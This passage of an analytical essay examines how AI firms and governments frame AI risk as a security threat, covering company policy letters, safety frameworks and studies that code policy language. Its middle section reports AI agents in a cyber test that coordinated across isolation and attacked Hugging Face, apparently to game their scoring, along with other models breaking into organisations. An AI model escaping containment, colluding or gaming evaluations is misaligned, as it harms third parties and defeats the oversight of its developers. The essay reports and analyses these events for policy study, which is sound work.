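In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied in March with a letter that presented the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It based most of its requests on this rivalry. It wanted the federal government to spare developers a patchwork of state laws, help sell American AI abroad, and protect the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI argued that the United States would effectively lose the race if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American developers could not.

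OpenAI's copyright request resembles a small securitising move, because the company pointed to a foreign threat and asked officials to lift a rule that might otherwise bind it. OpenAI would answer that American law already allowed training on copyrighted work as fair use, so it was asking for reassurance rather than an exception. The courts had not yet settled whether such training was fair use.

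Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent its own reply that month. It expected AI to match Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and it wanted tighter limits on chip exports, better security at AI laboratories and far more electricity. It also asked the government to test American and foreign models for abilities that matter to national security. A few weeks earlier, commenting on an international summit in Paris, Anthropic had said its research suggested that models could deceive their users and pursue unintended goals unless developers trained them very carefully.

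Both companies were writing to an administration that wanted to win the AI race. Their submissions show which arguments they expected to persuade it, but are poor evidence of what the companies feared most.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes more rules for frontier developers, including Anthropic, which would have to publish regular risk reports and pay independent evaluators to review them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay under the same title that also called for democracies to ally against autocracies. The Decoder, a technology news site, called that part "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

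### Thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a company's published policy for deciding when a model needs stronger protection before further training or release. Anthropic issued the first one in September 2023, and other leading developers followed. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a particular model, describing how it tested the model and which safeguards it chose.

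*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the promises in these frameworks as "if-then commitments". For instance, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model.

The companies' frameworks are an almost pure example of risk framing. The companies name conditions that could lead to harm, attach a precaution to each, and expect to repeat the process with every new model. In 2025 OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The frameworks describe attackers only by type, such as a novice or an expert team, and treat loss of control as a set of abilities to measure, such as how well a model can do AI research by itself.

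Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, compared the commitments to the rough first version of a software product. Companies publish something vague, find its flaws and revise it, because research thorough enough to justify a final version could take decades. He advised critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve their open questions.

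Readers could check a safety promise Anthropic made in 2023, which they can't do with a warning about the fate of humanity, but the company was free to rewrite it. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the fourth level still lacked the detailed warning signs the original promise required. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. It had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up document linked from its list of past versions.

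### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published for the general public in January, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and work far faster than people do. Readers are to imagine themselves as the national security adviser of a major state, who has to decide what to do. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably report the gravest security threat in a century or longer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) included the passage among his main warnings.

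Amodei's thought experiment adds something very like an enemy state to a danger that doesn't involve one. Loss of control is hard to picture, but any official can picture an unknown country with a large and brilliant population. Amodei left the inhabitants' motives open, saying they could be anything from obedient to alien. He did not claim that the country was hostile, but security advisers also prepare for countries whose intentions they can't read.

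The comparison fails because these geniuses would run in data centres that companies such as Anthropic own or rent, in countries with courts and police. Taken literally, the scenario would not call for deterring a foreign power, because the government could send inspectors to the building. Amodei's own remedies were much milder than the scenario might suggest. Semafor lists controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules.

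He also warned about human enemies. According to Semafor, the essay covers autocratic states that use AI for repression and individuals who make biological weapons, as well as AI that seizes power for itself. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries", a limit that The Decoder treated as his central demand. Because the essay combines three possible enemies, it can leave a reader mainly afraid of the most familiar one.

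### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools to help the world slow AI development if necessary, and that they were especially worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the companies to be able to slow down later but did not want a pause.

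Frontier lab employees asked for much less in their open letter than the Future of Life Institute did in its 2023 letter, which demanded an immediate stop. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter. According to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it. An employer's support makes a letter more influential, but it also makes signing safer, so the signatures are weaker evidence of how strongly the employees felt.

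In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into another company's systems. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

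He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

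Of Amodei's proposals, the second step comes closest to an exceptional measure. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or to develop products more slowly. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. A government that waived competition law because AI threatened humanity would be suspending a normal rule in the name of survival, though a legislature could also pass an exemption after ordinary debate.

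Most of the essay still frames advanced AI as a risk. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting progress, and he wanted to keep both commercial advantage and the American lead. He considered a pause premature in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he compared the effort to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He also supported stricter limits on China's access to advanced chips, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

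Amodei asked China to join an effort to protect everyone while arguing that China must not catch up, which weakened the appeal in Beijing. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Someone can believe both that loss of control threatens China too and that an autocracy should not have the best AI, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust a speaker who says both.

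### At the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, briefed the United Nations Security Council at a meeting France convened. The Council can declare that something threatens international peace and impose measures that bind every state. The United States and China can each veto such measures, so a speaker who wants the Council to act on behalf of humanity has to persuade both rivals.

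Amodei called managing AI the world's most important security issue and named biological terrorism and loss of control as the main dangers, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman said that people "could lose control of the future to AI" but also cautioned against "doomerism", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, spoke of a threat that no member would choose and none could contain alone, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

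Bengio describes a threat that endangers everyone and doesn't come from any enemy, which is close to a textbook case of macrosecuritisation. Amodei's requests were more modest. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and a way to report serious incidents across borders.

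In the same report, governments responded in line with their existing positions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and suggested that governments build up their own expertise. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The briefing gave the companies a prominent audience. By Balzacq's and Roe's standards, however, the companies had persuaded mainly those who already agreed, and they lacked the consent of the government with the most power over them.

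### Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. Claude had helped produce the proof, which other mathematicians were still checking. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where physicists designed the first atomic bomb. He wrote that the bomb was a homework problem by comparison, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

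Wang reasoned that if a machine could help with that proof, AI was now limited by practical knowledge and experiment rather than raw intelligence. He argued that AI would soon automate AI research, since this was much easier than the Riemann hypothesis. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his conclusion that it is "hard to imagine" people staying in control of AI that improves itself without limits. The argument has a weak step, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while AI researchers often need a long and expensive experiment to learn whether an idea works.

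Wang criticized "lazy" thinking in the industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and making it safe as the only remaining problem. He urged companies to leave the "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. The next day he wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wanted every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of speeding up AI research. Meta makes money from advertising to billions of users, so this would be easier for Meta than for a company that depends on having the best model.

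### Who attacked Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 it detected an intruder in its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents were responsible. The agents had been taking a test of their cyber abilities, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The event was a real case of AI acting against its makers' intentions, and speakers divided the blame for it differently.

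In its first announcement, OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In Fortune's account of the disclosure, two models, a newly released one and a stronger research system, "broke out" of an isolated test environment. Both descriptions are compatible with OpenAI's admission that the models were its own. But "incident" leaves out who acted, and "broke out" suggests that the models got past competent safeguards. Another possibility is that OpenAI built a test environment that could not contain them.

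In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test would score them.

In his September essay, Amodei drew on METR's investigation and described "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Calling them fanatics makes programs that were trying to get a good mark on a test easier to see as an enemy. The wording doesn't change what happened, or his argument that a stronger group with the same faults could do great damage. But it matters for the remedy, because governments fight fanatics, whereas the usual response to badly trained software is to retrain it and fine the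 company that released it.

He was more careful about responsibility. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the event as one company's failure, because similar incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier company to behave as if it had been at fault. This meant voluntarily accepting a share of the blame, but it also benefits the industry by treating one company's liability as a problem shared by every company.

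Politicians were less interested in the agents' psychology. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported in September, focusing on the company rather than the software. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council, "We were attacked by AI". He added that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This case complicates the view of AI danger as a contest between states, because the attackers came from an American company and a Chinese model helped the defence.

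KTVU lists several disclosures by other companies that year. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by a security firm. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Google would have had a reason to publish this story at once if stories of dangerous AI were simply good advertising. Companies seem more willing to warn about future AI in general than to disclose a particular break-in that could lead to a lawsuit.

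### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics think AI companies gain from their own warnings in at least three ways. Warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, which impresses investors, as British government scientists pointed out in 2023. Strict rules adopted in response may burden small rivals more than rich incumbents. Legislators who worry about extinction may also neglect the harm that AI already does to workers or to people wrongly assessed by an algorithm.

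The timing of Amodei's essays strengthens the first suspicion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei published the September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. The shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

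The rise proves little about the announcement, because *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site, gives three other reasons for optimism that day: speculation about strong revenue, reports of an upcoming encryption announcement, and the inclusion of the shares in stock indexes that many funds must track. Still, investors at least did not regard six weeks as a serious loss.

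The charge about rivals is harder to judge. Amodei has said that Anthropic tries to spare smaller companies, and he points to laws in California and New York whose main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that such exemptions protect them, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. The charge also fits some companies and texts better than others. In 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, which would reduce regulation rather than add to it. Amodei's second essay recommends that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a better one. That would slow every developer, but it would also make it harder for those behind to overtake the leader.

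The executives warned of harms to ordinary life as well as extinction. Amodei said in January that AI could disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and Altman spoke to the Security Council about the concentration of power. They said much less about biased decisions or intrusive monitoring by present systems, which is the neglect that Bareis and colleagues had in mind. The companies' texts can't show whether the warnings distracted legislators from acting on those harms.

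A company's sacrifices are a better test of its sincerity than its statements, because a company that did not believe its own warnings could publish the same essay as one that did. A step is stronger evidence if a company that was only pretending would lose too much by taking it. Developers took several such steps in 2026.

| What the company did | What it gave up | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
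| Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June | A large part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's own estimate | Criminal use of the model would also have hurt Anthropic |
| Meta delayed Muse for months | Sales, and ground in a race it was not winning | The model may have needed more work anyway |
| OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Revenue from a finished model | Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and they might sue |
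| Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks | Time, against American rivals who are rarely more than a few months behind | It also needed better protection against theft of the model |

The halted release is probably the strongest of these. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model, its own researchers had raised the concerns, and its competitors were still selling theirs. But a car maker that found faulty brakes in its cars would have had reason to make the same decision. The halt is good evidence that OpenAI thought the model could do harm that would also damage the company, and weaker evidence that it feared for humanity.

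Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic could check the training delay, since the company had set the original date and would itself decide when it was ready to start. The post nevertheless accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus described the delay as a risk to revenue, while Amodei's essay a month later presented it as an example of leadership.

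The six-week delay was a real concession, but it did not slow Anthropic to its 2025 pace. After Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with a six-week gap would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Amodei also acknowledged that smaller experiments continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

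Records from before a company had a product to sell help rebut the simplest charge, that its executives invented the danger to promote the company. Amodei co-wrote a research paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented the concern to promote Anthropic. His later proposals could still be self-interested, because a person can sincerely believe in a danger and prefer the remedies that suit his company. Only internal messages in which executives discussed a warning before publishing it could show how much each motive counted, and even those might show several motives at once.

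Karpf's criticism avoids this problem. He supposed that Amodei's concern was genuine and asked why that should entitle the industry to police itself. Developers may also have an interest in being believed about a danger that could still be real.

### The authority to declare a threat

Developers are well placed to report the danger because they see a model months before anyone else and can read records of its behaviour that no government holds. This is an extreme form of the expert authority that Hansen and Nissenbaum described, since an outside computer scientist can examine a public network but needs permission to examine an unreleased model.

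AI developers have a much weaker claim to decide what should follow. Nobody elected them, and the people who would bear the risk include billions who have never used their products. Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He also warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026).

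An AI company can stop building AI without anyone's permission, unlike a government that asks for emergency powers. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

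Bengio rejected the first of these reasons at the Council, telling members not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, since the companies had created the race by their own choices. He is right about the companies together, and Amodei may be right about each one separately, because a single company that stopped would change little if the others went on. This is a good argument for a rule that binds all of them, though it does little to justify letting any of them decide how fast to go before such a rule exists.

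Amodei's last reason depends on a judgement that outsiders can't check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi could find no explanation of why Amodei thought Anthropic could build such systems safely, or of how he would find out if he was wrong. The evaluators Anthropic has invited in could help detect such a mistake, but thezvi reports that the laboratories have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

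Representative Greg Casar accepted the companies' warnings but rejected their remedy in favor of a simpler one. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote on the day of Amodei's second essay, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. Companies can't prevent people who take their warnings seriously from supporting a different remedy.

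Amodei says voluntary measures are not enough. He wants Congress to require tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, with the power to block a dangerous model. Without such a law, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safety work has gone well enough to start training the next model.

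## Studies that count and code the words

Two people who read the same official documents closely might quote different sentences. Some researchers try to limit that freedom by applying the same method to every passage. They sort passages into categories, or have a computer record which words appear near each other, and publish numbers that other people can check. The results still depend on which texts the researchers chose and how they prepared them, even though numbers look firmer than quotations.

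### Coding 25 American texts

Coding means attaching labels to passages. A coder might attach the labels "militarization" and "security" to a sentence that urges the Pentagon to buy AI for targeting, and the label "regulation" to a sentence about safety tests. Counting the labels shows which subjects take up most of a text. Two labels co-occur when the coder attaches them to the same passage or overlapping ones, and frequent co-occurrence suggests the writers connect the two subjects.

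Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts with 30 codes. They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added more after a round of reading. The texts came from government bodies, from scientific organisations and independent experts, and from the press, mainly CNN and The New York Times. To find the government texts, they searched department websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

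The most frequent codes were "security", with 1,367 uses, and "risk", with 1,135, which is unsurprising because the documents were chosen for discussing security and risk. The collection can be used to compare its texts, but not to measure how much of what Americans say about AI concerns security. Despite this selection, two of the 25 texts read more like normal politics, including a 2024 speech on AI and development by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state.

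In these texts, the presence of an enemy distinguishes talk of military measures from talk of rules much better than the word "threat" does. "Adversary" co-occurred with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, although the coders used "militarization" (575 times) and "regulation" (457 times) about equally often. "Risk" had the opposite pattern, co-occurring with "militarization" 27 times and with "regulation" 66 times. "Threat" showed little difference, with 11 and 7 co-occurrences.

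"Catastrophic" co-occurred with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization". Perhaps writers who feared a catastrophe were thinking of loss of control and saw no military solution to it. However, "control" could also cover export controls or arms control, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not define the code in their article.

### The commission and the executive order

The clearest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that Biden signed in October 2023. Congress set up the NSCAI in 2018 to advise on AI and defence.

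| Code, as a share of all codings in the document | NSCAI report | Executive order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concluded that the commission used threat framing and the White House mostly risk framing. The commission's report had 696 references to China, and "adversary" made up 5.5 per cent of its codings. In the White House order, "risk" alone made up 42.24 per cent of the codings. They suggested that each body's mandate had shaped its language.

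They cite the commission's interim report of November 2019, but they probably coded a different document. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) has about 70 pages, so 696 references would be roughly ten per page. Elegant (2019) reported in *Collaborate or Isolate?* that the interim report mentioned China more than 50 times. The final report, which the commission approved in March 2021, ran to 750 pages according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), so 696 references would be slightly less than one per page.

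The mix-up also affects a second explanation that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered for their contrast, that threat framing was more common under Trump and risk framing under Biden. They called the evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government was fairly mild. If they coded the final report, their main example of threat framing came out six weeks into Biden's presidency, which weakens this explanation further.

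Percentages make a long report comparable with a short order, but the count of 696 and the totals for all 25 texts are not adjusted for length. A 750-page report contributes far more to those totals than the one-sentence extinction statement in the same collection. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, 16 chapters give the main recommendations and a set of "Blueprints for Action" explains how to carry them out, so a coder would also encounter many proposals twice.

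A harder problem is that the codes partly measure a document's subject. Of the documents coded in the article, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security has the highest share of "militarization", at 43.7 per cent. The service writes neutral briefings for Congress and avoids recommending policies. A briefing on military uses of AI will score high on "militarization" even if its author opposes militarising AI.

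The commission and the White House were also writing about different technology. In its interim report, NSCAI set aside artificial general intelligence, AI that could do all the intellectual work people can, and focused on "narrow" systems for particular tasks. Biden's order came after ChatGPT and placed special duties on the developers of the most powerful general models. Part of the gap between 10.67 and 1.60 per cent may reflect the difference between advising on defence and writing rules for a new industry.

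References to China are ambiguous too. The interim report calls China "our most serious strategic competitor", but Elegant noted that it also recommended working with China on standards for responsible AI. In a count of references to China, both passages register as evidence of a hostile rival.

Still, the contrast is clear from reading the two texts, and it is too large to come from a few doubtful codings. Its cause is less certain. Separating the effect of an institution's mandate from that of the president's politics would require texts that differ in only one of the two. Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not list among their sources, would have helped because it came from the same White House as the order but addressed the security agencies.

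### Humanity in the scientists' statements

Most of the scientific and technical texts took humanity as the referent object. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells based this finding on quotations and a word cloud of three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In their 2024 Beijing statement, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They asked for research and international governance, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the statements as macrosecuritisation in the language of risk.

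The finding is plausible, but three statements from one series of meetings are a narrow basis for it. Scientists from rival countries could hardly have agreed on a text that put one nation's security first. The exceptions in the collection had national purposes. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead, and conservative think tanks wrote Project 2025 as a programme for an American government. Project 2025 is also an odd choice for a collection of technical and scientific texts.

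Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that even articles rejecting talk of extinction present humanity as threatened. Their example comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but the passage they quote mentions only "the public and policymakers". They report no separate findings for CNN or The New York Times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classed the 2023 extinction statement as threat framing because it names extinction, calls for urgent action and compares AI with nuclear war. Another coder could have read it as milder and grouped it with the scientists' statements. Such disagreements are normal, so researchers often have two people code the same passages separately and measure how far they agree. If two coders each label half of 100 passages "threat" at random, they will agree on about 50, so a raw percentage can make the coding look more reliable than it is. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic,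 corrects for this and gives 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells publish no such figure, so a reader can't tell how many of the labels another coder would have chosen.

Jakaria (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, read 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025 and found that they presented AI in three ways, as an opportunity, as a risk and as something to control. He selected the documents to balance optimistic, critical and regulatory views and coded them for opportunity, risk and control, so these three patterns were almost certain to appear. He writes that the coding was "cross-checked" but gives no counts or measure of agreement. Many of the documents are research articles about the effects of AI, such as a study of unemployment, and Jakaria treats their findings as examples of risk discourse. He also describes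 algorithmic bias and job losses as existential threats in the sense of securitisation theory, although a writer can warn about either without claiming that anyone's survival is at stake. His study is a useful overview of topics but adds little evidence about security framing.

### Word networks from three jurisdictions

A computer can apply the same rule to every sentence, which removes the problem of disagreement between coders. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) ask why governments that all talk about safety and risk write such different rules. They used a computer to compare policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

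Guo and Zhang's program first divided the texts into tokens, the units it would count. It joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single tokens and split Chinese sentences, which have no spaces, into words. It then moved a window of 15 tokens along each text and recorded which words appeared together in the window. They chose 15 to match the length of a complex policy clause.

Common words often meet by chance, so Guo and Zhang corrected for frequency with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

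NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, p(y) is the share that contain word y, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. Suppose a text has 10,000 windows, with "safety" in 200 of them, "health" in 100, and both in 20. Then p(x) is 0.02, p(y) is 0.01 and p(x,y) is 0.002. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in about two windows, so they appear together ten times as often as expected by chance. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and dividing it by −ln 0.002, which is 6.21, gives an NPMI of 0.37. A score of 0 means that two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that neither ever appears without the other.

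Guo and Zhang linked associated words in a network and measured how central each word was. A word's degree centrality is the share of the other words it links to. For example, the EU's figure of 0.367 for "high risk" is consistent with links to 18 of 49 other words. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected words, and Guo and Zhang used it to find the procedures through which each government exercises power.

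| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generation and synthesis (0.484) |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" by NPMI | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang argue from these results that the three governments regulate different things under one name. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States treats it as a system to make more reliable, and China treats it as infrastructure that must be stable for society to remain orderly. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think governments cannot overcome it through technical adjustments to their rules.

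### How much text stands behind the scores

Guo and Zhang conclude from the words that appear near "safety" in the American texts that Americans see safety as an engineering property. This might be true, but the evidence depends on single uses of words. As a 15-token window moves through a text, a word that occurs once appears in 15 successive windows, and "robustness" and "reliability", the second-closest neighbour of "safety", each appear in exactly 15. Both may come from the same sentence, and the conclusion needs more evidence than that. The European result is much better supported, since "health" occurs 83 times and shares 715 windows with "safety".

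The published scores and window counts imply that there were about 2,000 windows in total for the American texts. Biden's order alone is roughly 20,000 words long, while the 49 American words in Guo and Zhang's appendix occur more than 1,900 times in total. The program therefore seems to have dropped almost all the other words before it placed the windows, so 15 tokens could stretch over several sentences. It apparently kept more of the Chinese vocabulary, since ordinary verbs such as "add" and "ensure" appear only in the Chinese network. If so, a Chinese window covers a shorter stretch of text, and two words had to be closer together in Chinese to count as neighbours.

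The scores are also hard to compare across the three columns because *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows, so most words will often be near it by chance. The word for rights or interests appears in 75 windows, all of which contain *anquan*, yet the pair scores only 0.225. "Robustness" shares 14 of its 15 windows with "safety" and scores higher, at 0.383. A lower score in China therefore does not mean a weaker association.

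Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that bridges technical and political terms. It has the most links in the Chinese network, but its degree centrality, 0.286, is the same as that of "safety" in both the American and the European networks. Their appendix also reports betweenness, a measure of bridging based on how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051 and "algorithm" scores 0.286.

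Translation adds to the difficulty because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which are separate words with separate links in the English texts. This alone accounts for some of *anquan*'s prominence. Guo and Zhang could have merged the two English words and rerun the comparison to see how much of the difference remained.

The neighbouring words need interpretation too. Guo and Zhang take "stability" to mean social order, as it often does in Chinese politics. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to provide safe, stable and continuous services, where "stable" means the service keeps working. In that sense "stability", the closest Chinese neighbour, resembles the American "reliability". A person would have to read the passages to decide which meaning is more common.

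### Which AI the American texts discuss

The American texts in the network study seem to have little to do with frontier AI. Their most frequent term is "automated system", which occurs 209 times, while "privacy" occurs 72 times, "discrimination" 49, "safety" 26 and "security" 25. None of the 49 words in the American table refers to weapons, foreign rivals or general-purpose models. In the European texts, "general-purpose AI" occurs 216 times and "systemic risk" 132 times.

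Guo and Zhang do not list all their documents. "Automated systems" was the standard term in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with unfair treatment in areas such as hiring, lending and schooling. The Blueprint or a similar text may make up much of the American collection, which would explain why education, employment and finance are so central in the network. "AI" occurs only 151 times, which looks low if the collection contains all of Biden's order, where the abbreviation appears in almost every paragraph.

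The type of document also affects the networks. "Conformity assessment" is central in the European network because the AI Act is a product law that requires them. Congress has passed no comparable law, so the American texts contain advice and instructions to agencies. A statute and a set of principles will produce different networks even when two governments have the same idea of the danger. A fairer test would compare texts of the same kind on the same danger, such as the sections on loss of control in the EU's code of practice and in China's 2025 framework.

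Such a test might also weaken the claim that the three governments have no common object, since all three endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about problems of control. Shared words can hide different aims, as Guo and Zhang warn. Their networks are good evidence that European law treats AI as a product, but much weaker evidence that governments cannot coordinate on any danger.

### Whether a count can find a securitising move

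A securitising move has several parts, such as the threat to survival and the call for urgent measures, which a speaker can spread over several sentences or put into one sentence of a long report. A word count records these parts but does not show whether the speaker connected them. It also counts denials, so the sentence "AI is not an existential threat" adds one "existential" and one "threat" to the total. Human coders can recognise a denial, but only if their coding rules cover denials.

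A government can take an unusual measure in calm language. "Militarization" made up only 1.60 per cent of the codings in Biden's order. Yet Biden used the Defense Production Act to make the developers of the most powerful models report on their training and tests. The Act is a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard such reporting as compatible with normal politics, since drug makers and airlines have similar duties. That describes the duty fairly, but Biden imposed it under a defence law, without a new vote in Congress. A researcher would have to code the legal powers in a document as well as its vocabulary to detect this.

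Neither study examined votes, budgets or replies from the intended audience, so neither can show whether anyone accepted a claim. Guo and Zhang assume that governments have already securitised AI and ask what their institutions did with it afterwards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk framing supports more lasting and cooperative policy than threat framing does. The coding can't support that conclusion because it records what people wrote, not how well the resulting policies worked. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use historical examples, rather than the coding, to argue that national measures can be a step towards global ones.

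Both collections also end before the American texts of 2026. Trump's order that agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" will make it harder to extend the studies to that year. In a search for "AI", the subject would seem to disappear from new federal documents within weeks, while counting "superintelligence" as a sign of existential fear would show a sudden rise in alarm based on routine notices about software purchases. Researchers will have to count the old and new names as one term, and then pick out by hand the passages in which an official means a system more capable than any human.

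## Identities and alliances built on the threat

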